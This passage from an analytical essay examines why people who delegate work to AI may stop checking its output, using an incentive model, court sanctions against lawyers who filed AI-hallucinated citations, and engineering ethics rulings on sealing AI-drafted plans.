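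| Delegates, strong checker | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegates, weak checker whose loss from failure is 12 | 0.49 | 13% | 68% | 1.1 | 5.6 |

Unchecked delegation makes the worker better off and the institution worse off because they value correct results and saved labour differently. The share of correct results falls by ten percentage points. The worker loses 0.10 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 from this drop but saves 2.5 in labour. The institution loses 0.10 × (14 + 12) = 2.6 and values the saved labour at only 0.75.

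Whether the worker checks depends on how much they gain from catching an error. If checking took no effort and caught every error, it would raise the worker's utility by K = (1 − p_a) × [(b_W + ℓ_W) × p_w − C_w], which is 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) = 2.8 here. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit and lowers utility by 1 per unit, so starting to check benefits the worker only if 2αK is more than 1.

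For the strong checker, 2αK is 5.6, so checking is well worth the effort. The best effort is √(K/2α) − 1/(2α), or about 0.68, and both the worker and the institution do better than if the work were done by hand. For the weak checker, 2αK is 0.84, so checking would return at most 84% of the effort put into it. This worker checks nothing, and the institution gets 4.9. A worker checks only if their reliability is above about 0.18.

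### Raising the cost of failure

Increasing the worker's loss from failure is only a partial remedy in this example. If the weak checker's loss doubles from 6 to 12, K rises to 4.375 and the worker starts checking, at an effort of about 0.49. That effort catches only about 13% of the AI's errors. The institution's utility rises from 4.9 to about 5.6, still well below the 6.75 it would get from manual work.

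A harsher penalty doesn't make the arrangement worthwhile for the institution. The model only covers losses up to 14, where doing the job by hand is worth nothing to the worker. At that loss, the institution gets about 5.8. Even if the weak checker verified with full effort, only 71% of results would be correct and the institution would get about 6.1. The institution should have this person do the task by hand, or make the errors easier to find. With the original loss of 6, it breaks even once reliability reaches about 0.37.

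Huang and colleagues similarly find, across their range of workers, that when a worker falls short of the employer's standard, improving their ability to verify usually costs less than making them faster at the task itself. They also consider paying workers directly for checking, where the employer can observe it. In their illustration, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort leads more workers to verify. The weak checker would barely respond, though, putting in an effort of about 0.08 and catching 2% of the errors. Experiments on incentives are a better guide than this model to how real people respond.

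In this model, a choice is "rational" if it is the best one for the worker, given the payoffs. A client's losses count only to the extent that they affect the worker, for example through a lost bonus or a bad conscience. Calling the weak checker's choice rational therefore doesn't excuse it. Unlike someone who has grown complacent, this worker signs the output knowing that it has a 35% chance of being wrong and that nobody has checked it. Even a volitionist, who would excuse a person for not realising that they ought to check, would have little reason to excuse a worker who knew they owed the client a check and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

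The firm can make the same calculation. If it rewards speed and workers bear few of the consequences of failure, it can predict that some will stop checking, and it shares the blame when they do. Tight deadlines can have a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues extend the model to limit a worker's time or attention, some workers who would have done the task by hand instead delegate it and don't check the result. A worker who is weak at checking may owe it to the client to do the work by hand rather than try to check more carefully.

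### Sudden switches

The model sorts workers into three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation and verified delegation. For any given level of checking, the worker's utility rises or falls linearly as d increases, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. A tiny change in circumstances can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other.

Suppose a weak checker is quick at the task, so the cost of doing it by hand is about 1.4 instead of 2.5. This person works by hand if the cost is 1.39, but delegates everything and checks nothing if it is 1.41. The switch hardly changes their own utility, but it lowers the institution's from about 7.1 to 4.9. A manager watching for a slow decline in care would see no sign of it until after the switch.

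A slight improvement in a worker's ability to check can also harm the institution. Suppose that manual work costs 1 and the worker's reliability rises from 0.35 to 0.36. The worker now prefers verified delegation to manual work, and checking effort jumps from 0 to 0.76. The institution's utility falls from 7.2 to about 7.05, because at this reliability verified delegation is still worth less to it than manual work.

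With the paper's default functions, a worker who already delegates starts checking gradually rather than all at once as reliability passes 0.18. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a small cost to the model for relying heavily on the AI makes some workers delegate part of the time, which smooths the jump but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system reviewed briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. The reviewer's instructions gave the costs of checking and of missing an error. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched abruptly from hardly checking to checking everything, near the point where those costs broke even. The reviewer was a single AI model given explicit costs, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

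### When better AI makes the output worse

Suppose the quick, weak checker whose manual cost is 1 gets an AI that is right 70% of the time instead of 65%. With the old AI, this worker's utility was 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from unchecked delegation. With the new one, unchecked delegation gives 3.8, so the worker switches to it. The share of correct results then falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. For this worker, any AI with an accuracy between about 68% and 74% leaves the institution worse off than no AI.

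Giving a worker access to AI can make the institution worse off only if two conditions hold. First, the worker's interests must diverge from the institution's. Huang and colleagues point out that if both valued success, failure and effort identically, access to AI could never lower the institution's utility. Second, the AI must be less accurate than the worker. If a costless AI is at least as accurate as the worker, the institution does no worse in this model than with manual work, even if nobody checks the output. The second condition seriously limits where the loss can occur, because on many tasks the best current systems are more accurate than the people who use them.

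*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides a limited capacity among many projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, a more capable AI always raises total output, because the worker puts the effort saved on one project into others. Output can fall only when the worker overestimates the AI. Huang and colleagues' model has only one project, so the saved effort benefits only the worker. Which model fits an office depends partly on what people do with the time they save. Even in Qi and Wang's model, a worker with accurate beliefs isn't fully aligned with the firm, because the firm pays for the AI on every project the worker takes on.

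In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show that improving an AI can lower productivity even without a conflict between worker and employer. In their model, the AI either performs well or fails, and improvement raises its performance when it works but leaves its chance of failure unchanged. The worker responds by putting in less effort, including when the AI fails. This lowers average productivity only if the returns to extra input diminish quickly enough.

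### When the AI is nearly always right

A highly accurate AI removes the danger that the output will be worse than manual work, but it also gives workers less reason to check. In the example with a manual cost of 2.5, even the strong checker stops verifying once the AI is right about 94% of the time. The institution, which has more to lose, would want some checking until the AI is right about 99% of the time. Between those two levels, an employer may count on its staff to catch the remaining errors, but they have no self-interested reason to do so.

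Penalties also become less practical as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the weak checker starts to check once the loss from failure exceeds about 8. That threshold rises to about 84 if the AI is right 95% of the time.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for firms that can see whether output is correct but not how hard anyone worked. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. Better-designed pay schedules slow this growth, but the payment still grows without limit as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm may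 sensibly prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues' solution is for the firm to plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus for each one that a worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how often the firm plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If the analyst's firm had planted a false growth figure in one report in twenty, she would have had a reason to open the sources however good the agent was. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or workers will learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

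### What the model leaves out

Nobody measured the values in the example, and some results depend on the curve that links effort to detection. With the paper's default curve, a better AI leads to fewer missed errors, but cutting its error rate to a quarter only halves the rate at which errors slip past a worker who still checks. With the exponential curve that Lijo uses, and that Huang and colleagues also discuss, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate as long as the worker still checks. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. A worker who checks optimally then lets errors through in 0.85% of tasks, however often the AI errs, until the AI's own error rate drops below that figure and the worker stops checking. With other curves, this result no longer holds exactly.

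It is generous to assume that workers know how accurate the AI is. If the quick, weak checker believes that the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, they delegate, and the institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Lijo calculates that, in his example, a worker who thinks an error-prone AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the AI therefore adds to the under-checking that occurs even when workers know its accuracy.

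The model covers a single task, so nobody in it learns, loses skill or gains a reputation. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates many workers over repeated tasks. They learn how reliable the AI really is only when they check its output, and using it unchecked gives them a less precise and more favorable impression. Not checking can therefore become self-reinforcing, because workers who stop checking no longer collect the evidence that might lead them to start again.

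The worker in Huang and colleagues' model also never mistakes a correct AI output for a wrong one, which real reviewers do. When the researchers applied the model to data on chest X-rays, they dropped the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI, because the model doesn't allow for them. For the clinician they use as an example, 38 cases remained. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. From these figures and the time spent on each case, the researchers infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better without it. They present this as an illustration, and it could hardly be a test of rationality, because they worked out how much the clinician cared about being right by assuming that the clinician's effort was already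 optimal. Testing whether people check less, as the model predicts, requires studies that observe them at work.

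## Lawyers who sign AI-drafted court filings

Employers seldom see whether their staff checked a report, but courts can check lawyers' work more easily because the judge and the other side can look up every case a filing cites. If a case does not exist, the judge usually asks the lawyer how it got into the filing and often publishes the answer. Judges have written more than 2,000 decisions about filings that contain hallucinations, meaning false material that a language model generated, such as an invented case or quotation. These decisions are the fullest public record in any field of what an institution demands from people who sign AI-assisted work.

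### What a signature certifies

In the US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion, and a party without a lawyer must sign their own. Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later argues from such a paper certifies four things:

- They are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
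- Evidence supports the factual claims, or probably will after further investigation.
- Evidence, or a reasonable lack of information, supports any denial of the other side's claims.

An invented case breaches the second item, because a fake opinion is not existing law.

Under Rule 11, the signer certifies a filing only to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. A lawyer who reads a cited case carefully but misunderstands a difficult passage has usually complied, while one who never opened the case has not, even if they sincerely trusted it. The rule is therefore milder than strict liability, but it does not excuse lawyers who never thought to check.

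The duty is also personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that signers cannot delegate the duty, and that judges could therefore sanction only the individual signer under the rule at the time. A 1993 amendment made law firms jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances, but it did not remove the signer's own duty.

A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, but no more than is needed to deter the signer and others from doing the same thing. The size of a fine is therefore a poor measure of how much blame a lawyer deserves.

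### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers must also follow rules of professional conduct, and they can lose their licence for a serious breach. Most US states base these rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). Three of the model's duties matter most for AI-drafted filings.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have the knowledge, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably calls for, which includes keeping up with the risks of relevant technology. The duty of candour forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or knowingly leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites an invented case in good faith may not breach this duty when filing, but does breach it by keeping quiet after learning that the case doesn't exist. The duty of supervision requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff meet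 professional standards.

In July 2024 the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers don't have to become experts in AI, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarize a large set of contracts can first compare a few summaries with the originals. If those are accurate, the lawyer need not reread the whole set. But lawyers must review all the AI's analysis and citations before they submit a court filing. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure people are trained.

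Opinion 512 also covers fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends fifteen minutes instructing an AI tool to draft a pleading may charge for those fifteen minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer on a fixed fee gets no extra pay for the review. The opinion is only advice, since state authorities and courts decide what binds lawyers, but it made it hard to claim that the duties were unclear.

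### From bad faith to a duty to read

The first widely known ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), came from a federal court in New York. A lawyer in an injury suit against an airline used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

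Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure what they file is accurate. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Judges in that part of the country had to find bad faith before imposing sanctions on their own initiative, and Castel found it in the lawyers' false statements and "conscious avoidance" of the truth. *Mata* therefore did not settle what happens to a careless but honest lawyer.

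In *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment on two cases, the English High Court considered lawyers who rely on other people's research. In one case, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the judges did not accept her account of where the cases came from. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited in the filings did not exist, and the solicitor said his client had done the research. The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research.

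The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or got it from someone else, just as they must check a trainee's work. At least as far as the signer's own duty goes, then, using an AI agent is like delegating to a subordinate, even though there is no second person to blame. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but decided not to start any. They called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

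*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California employment case, defined the duty more precisely. The employee's lawyer drafted the appeal briefs, had ChatGPT improve them, and used other AI tools to check the result for errors. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025), 21 of the 23 citations in question had quotations or topics that did not appear in the cases. Proskauer reports that the lawyer said he hadn't checked the quotations by hand because he didn't know that AI often invents sources.

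The California Court of Appeal (2025) held that no court filing should contain a citation, from any source, that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". It fined the lawyer $10,000 and ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion. Not knowing about AI hallucinations was no defence, because a lawyer who reads the cases doesn't need to know about them. Using a second AI tool to check the first didn't help either, because the lawyer still had to read the cases himself.

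Stating the duty this way helps because courts often can't establish whether anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them but said that no generative AI had written that part of the brief. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts, the judges did not need to decide where the cases came from before they struck out the citations, referred the matter to the disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers have to verify citations with or without AI.

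A lawyer may not think of an internet search as using AI. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior English prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the case seems to have come from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### The paralegal's check in *Del Biaggio*

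*Noland* left open whether a lawyer who arranges for a competent assistant to check every citation has done enough. In July 2026, another panel of the California Court of Appeal said in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* that this is not enough.

The opening brief for Del Biaggio, who was appealing, contained invented quotations on points that mattered to the appeal. According to extracts from the court's opinion that Eugene Volokh published at Reason, Del Biaggio's lawyer told the court that his office used AI in line with guidance from the State Bar of California and had people check all output against primary sources. He blamed a misunderstanding. He had added the quotations during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked every source in an earlier draft, but after a brief exchange she believed he had already checked the new ones himself, so nobody checked them.

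The judges accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, but held that his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked. Under the State Bar's guidance, "a *lawyer* must review" AI output for accuracy before submitting it to a court, and no lawyer was ever going to read the cases he had added. He was also busy with another trial and unavailable to supervise the final version, which made it even less reasonable to expect a paralegal to answer for his claims about cases he had apparently never seen.

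The judges thought he had also missed a red flag. The quotations stated exactly the proposition he wanted to establish, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had found nothing of the kind when he researched the same question in the trial court. Their reasoning suggests that people who delegate research should be most suspicious of results that are both convenient and new to them. The consulting analyst could have questioned the 8 percent growth figure in the same way if she had known roughly how fast the client's market was growing.

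The lawyer was also slow to correct the errors. When the other side, the Bansens, asked the court to sanction him, he realised that nobody had properly checked the brief. In his written reply he said only that he deeply regretted "any errors". He waited more than three months, until a few days before the oral argument, to send a letter that identified and withdrew the false statements. He argued that the errors had harmed nobody, but the judges disagreed because false accounts of the law waste the time of the court and of the lawyers who have to correct them.

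They gave him credit for admitting that he had used AI without checking its output, offering some explanation and eventually correcting the record. They ordered him to pay $1,500 to the court and nothing to the Bansens.

This holding required the lawyer to personally review the main authorities his argument relied on. It did not forbid paralegals to check citations, and an assistant who compares every quotation with the original is a valuable safeguard. The distinction makes sense because a paralegal can confirm that a quotation appears on page 412, but the lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the argument, and can't do so without reading it.

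The extra reading also reduces the value of delegation. If the lawyer must read every important case, AI can save time on finding cases and drafting sentences but not on understanding the law. This burden is modest for a brief that depends on five decisions, but it grows if AI tools make it easy to cite fifty.

### Delaware: expert users and late arrivals

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee careful use of it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, and left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In January 2026, the other side pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in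 the brief.

The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but he only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. For example, the brief still cited a real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, though that decision concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Someone who looks up the citation will find a real case with the right name, and will discover the error only by reading the decision.

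In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain in July why she should not sanction them. She applied Delaware's own Rule 11, which has a similar certificate, and wrote that the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry are "nondelegable" and that lawyers could not meet them by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She also rejected the lawyer's complaint that the other side should have talked to him before telling the court, because there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

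On 13 November she fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa notes that she did not penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

The federal court in Delaware dealt with a more sympathetic signer that month. He was local counsel, a lawyer licensed where the case is heard who files papers written by lawyers from another state. He received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors. A magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

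The lateness did not cancel local counsel's duty, because he could have refused to sign or asked the court for more time. It may have made him less blameworthy, and his candour may also have counted in his favour. In *Lexos v. Overstock* in February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas likewise treated the breach and the penalty as separate questions. It found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated authorities had violated Rule 11(b), but it released one of them from further sanctions.

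### Certifying that a human checked

Some courts now want a specific promise about AI on top of the ordinary signature. On 20 November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, posted a rule that takes effect at the start of 2027. Lawyers and people who represent themselves will have to certify that a human verified all the authorities and quotations they cite, as Shirley Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports. If they break the rule, the judges may:

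- treat the affected issue as waived, so that the party loses the right to argue it;
- strike the document from the record;
- dismiss the appeal, or affirm the decision under appeal;
- impose a fine or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

In December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected an appeal on its merits and said it would also have dismissed the appeal as a sanction for the misuse of AI. Two months later its judges ordered a lawyer who had sued Frontier Airlines to pay the airline $1,000. They called her reckless for not confirming that the cases she cited existed and supported her claims, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

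The proposed rule drew the objection that existing rules are enough. Lawyers had made the same argument to the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, before it dropped a draft AI certificate in 2024, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. A lawyer who files an invented case does already violate the ordinary rules. The Tenth Circuit's clerk conceded this but said that people kept failing to comply. A certificate might remind lawyers to check their work when filing, and it makes the excuse "I didn't know" harder to believe, but people could also start signing it without reading it.

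Courts differ on who has to do the checking:

| Court | Who has to check |
|---|---|
| California Court of Appeal | The responsible lawyer, who must personally read the cases |
| Tenth Circuit | A human |
| A federal judge in Colorado | The filer "or another human" |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | A person responsible for the document |
| Connecticut state courts | The lawyer or self-represented person who files |

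The Colorado wording comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, the Oklahoma wording from the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *ORDER ADOPTING NEW PROCEDURAL RULE*, and the Connecticut wording from Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A paralegal's check would satisfy the Colorado certificate, but the order also keeps Rule 11 in force, so a signer whose certificate is accurate could still have failed to make the reasonable inquiry that rule requires. California's version is the most demanding and also the clearest, because compliance depends on whether the lawyer read the case.

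A serious drawback of penalties such as waiver and dismissal is that they fall on the client, who may not have known that the lawyer used AI. Lawyers probably take the threat seriously, since a client who loses an appeal this way may sue. But a client could lose a good argument because the lawyer skipped the reading, and fining the lawyer instead would avoid that.

### Who files this work, and what it costs them

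Most of the people courts catch filing AI hallucinations are not lawyers. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June 2026, and about 60% of them involved people representing themselves. In Britain, Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to self-represented people and 18 to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. Self-represented people have the same duty as lawyers not to mislead a court, but many can't afford a lawyer, don't know how to look up a case and have less reason to suspect an invented one.

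In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices often have nobody to spare for a second check, but they also make up much of the American legal profession, so their 90% share doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or face opponents who settle quietly.

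Sanctions vary widely, and the table adds outcomes to those described above. The Ohio case comes from Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026), the Oregon and Illinois cases from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the Delaware warning from an opinion by Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026).

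| Case | What stood out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Delaware, August 2026 | The lawyer recognised how serious the error was | Warning only |
| *Del Biaggio*, July 2026 | Late correction, but no intent to mislead | $1,500 |
| *Leiske*, November 2026 | A correction that kept the false law | $2,500 |
| *Mata*, June 2023 | Lawyers defended fake cases | $5,000 |
| Federal court, Ohio, February 2026 | Repeated violations by two lawyers | Contempt, $7,500 and referral for discipline |
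| *Noland*, September 2025 | Nearly all quotations in the opening brief were false | $10,000 and notice to the state bar |
| Federal court, Oregon, December 2025 | The lawyer was not candid or apologetic enough | $15,500 |
| Illinois, 2025 | The opposing firm had spent time exposing the fake citations | $59,500 from a firm and a partner |

These cases attracted attention, so they don't show the typical penalty. They do suggest that judges care a great deal about what lawyers do after someone finds the error. A US government lawyer made matters much worse for himself when, as Brinsa recounts, he told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake and didn't say that the false quotations came from an AI platform. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

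The largest sums tend to compensate opponents for their work, which can produce odd results because the amount depends partly on how diligent the opponent was. The Daily Journal reports that in *Noland*, the judges awarded the opposing lawyer nothing because he had not noticed the fabrications. He had been too busy with his own briefs to check the citations.

### Why the total rises while new cases fall

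Charlotin's database has grown quickly:

| Date of count | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The June 2025 count comes from eDiscovery Today (2025). Charlotin believes cases are becoming less common. Amanda Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives his figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

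The running total reaches a new high with every new case, even when new cases are becoming less frequent. The quarterly figures are the relevant ones for judging the trend.

The decline may well be real, but it is less certain than the quarterly figures make it look, because recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. At the end of December 2025, the database held only 712, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions during 2026, raising the count for those years by a third. If late additions raised the third quarter of 2026 by the same proportion, it would end up at about 500, more than the first quarter has now. The first quarter may grow too, although there has already been more time to add its missing decisions.

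Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern, so a drop in decisions this autumn may reflect how lawyers behaved last winter. In *Leiske*, the brief dates from January 2026 and the fine from November.

### Why detected cases can't give an error rate

The database can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because it gives neither the total number of such filings nor the number that are faulty. It includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

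Many errors never get that far. The opponent in *Noland* missed all the errors in that case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in one motion, while the opposing side flagged one false quotation. Judges can miss errors too, and two US federal judges have published faulty rulings after hallucinations went unnoticed. A false summary of a real case is harder to spot than an invented case, so if errors became subtler, the database would appear to show an improvement.

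Even counts of published decisions differ. In early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, the legal research service Lexis had attached its warning about suspect citations to 889 and its competitor Westlaw to 797. It can also be unclear whether a case involved AI. Another tracker listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, although the court had not established that AI was involved.

The same problem prevents the database from showing whether sanctions deter anyone. The number of decisions, D, depends on four things:

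D = N × h × m × q

N is the number of filings drafted with AI, h is the share of those drafts that contain a false citation, m is the share of those that the signer fails to catch, and q is the share of the missed ones that someone later detects and a judge writes about. Deterrence works mainly by lowering m, but the database shows only D.

If better models halve h while the number of AI-drafted filings grows by 60%, D falls by a fifth even if lawyers check exactly as they did before. That is about as much as the reported fall from the first quarter of 2026 to the third. With the same growth in filings, D also falls by a fifth if h falls by 60% but signers trust the better models more and let through a 25% larger share of the faulty drafts. Checking has then become worse, as the model of rational delegation predicts when AI grows more accurate. The surge in cases during 2025 also did not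 prove that fines were useless, since the use of AI was spreading and opponents had learned to look for fake citations.

Courts could get much better evidence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including whether each case supports the claim it is cited for. To test whether a new rule deters bad citations, they could do this before and after the rule takes effect and compare the results with those from similar courts without one. The Tenth Circuit's rule would be a good candidate if someone collected the first sample before January 2027.

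## Sign-off in engineering, software, medicine, auditing and research

US engineering bodies require the engineer who signs plans to have directed the work while it was being done. A careful read of the plans isn't enough, because a drawing shows what the designer decided but often not why, and it doesn't show what the designer forgot. Legal citations are easier to check, since a lawyer can usually find out whether a case supports an argument by reading the case.

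### Responsible charge

A licensed engineer in the United States vouches for plans and reports by applying a personal seal, and may do so only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement in the engineering process from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or supervise and control the people who make them. Only reviewing drawings after others have finished them doesn't qualify.

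The consulting analyst would have failed this test even if she had opened every source, because she gave the agent a paragraph of instructions and took no further part until the report was complete. Such a strict test makes sense for a design, since early choices, such as how much water a pipe must carry, may be hard to question once fifty drawings depend on them. But it also removes much of the benefit of an AI agent, which saves the most time when nobody has to follow its work.

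### Engineer A's report and plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the standard to AI in the case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE's magazine also printed in 2025. In the case, Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence as a writer. Engineer B, a mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts, has recently retired.

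A client hired Engineer A to write a report on an organic compound that may be contaminating groundwater, and to prepare plans and specifications for modifying groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The report included an analysis of data from that site. Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used.

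| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Wrote the first draft from the client's information, after a few refining prompts | Generated preliminary plans, with basic layouts and technical specifications |
| What Engineer A checked | Compared key facts with journal articles and searched for copied phrasing | Gave the plans a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
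| What the client noticed | A very polished introduction and a rougher data section, as if two people had written them | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |
| The Board's verdict | Partly ethical, partly unethical | Unethical, because Engineer A was not in responsible charge |

Engineer A marked the report as a draft but still sealed it, and did not tell the client about any use of AI in either piece of work.

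The Board did not object to the technology itself. About 35 years earlier, it had decided that engineers could seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting, provided the documents were prepared by the engineers or by people under their direction and control. In a later case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then offered design and construction services without any experience in the field. The Board considered this unethical. Engineer A, by contrast, was competent but no longer had the colleague who used to check the work.

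The Board decided that Engineer A's thorough checks had kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control, much as they would have if an intern had written the first draft. But it found two faults. The report did not cite the technical sources it should have, and Engineer A had entered the client's private information into the AI tool without permission. The Board said that using an open-source tool this way amounted to making the information public. That goes too far, because "open source" describes the licence on a program's code, and an engineer can run some open-source programs without sending data to anyone. Still, the client's consent mattered, and checking the report afterwards could not replace it.

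The design documents were a more serious problem. The Board held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. An engineer should give the AI guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations, understand its output, and accept the result only if it meets professional standards. Engineer A had skipped these steps, so sealing the plans violated licensure law as well as NSPE's code.

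The Board treated the errors in the plans as evidence of an inadequate review. The errors, particularly the missing safety features, are fairly good evidence, but a careful reviewer can also miss something. Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, Engineer A would have been just as much at fault if the barely checked plans had contained no errors.

The definition is harder to reconcile with the Board's leniency about the report. An AI wrote the first draft of the report too, and Engineer A checked it afterwards. Perhaps Engineer A was involved enough from the start, having watched the site for a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts. But Engineer A also supplied the information for the plans and adapted them to the site. The main difference seems to be how well Engineer A checked the two documents, which suggests that an excellent review after the fact can sometimes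 be enough.

Another possible explanation is that an engineer can check most statements in a report against a source but can't look up the decisions that make up a design. The Board doesn't make this distinction. An engineer who lets an agent produce a whole design and then spends a week checking every dimension can't tell from this case whether sealing it would be ethical.

### Does the client have to know?

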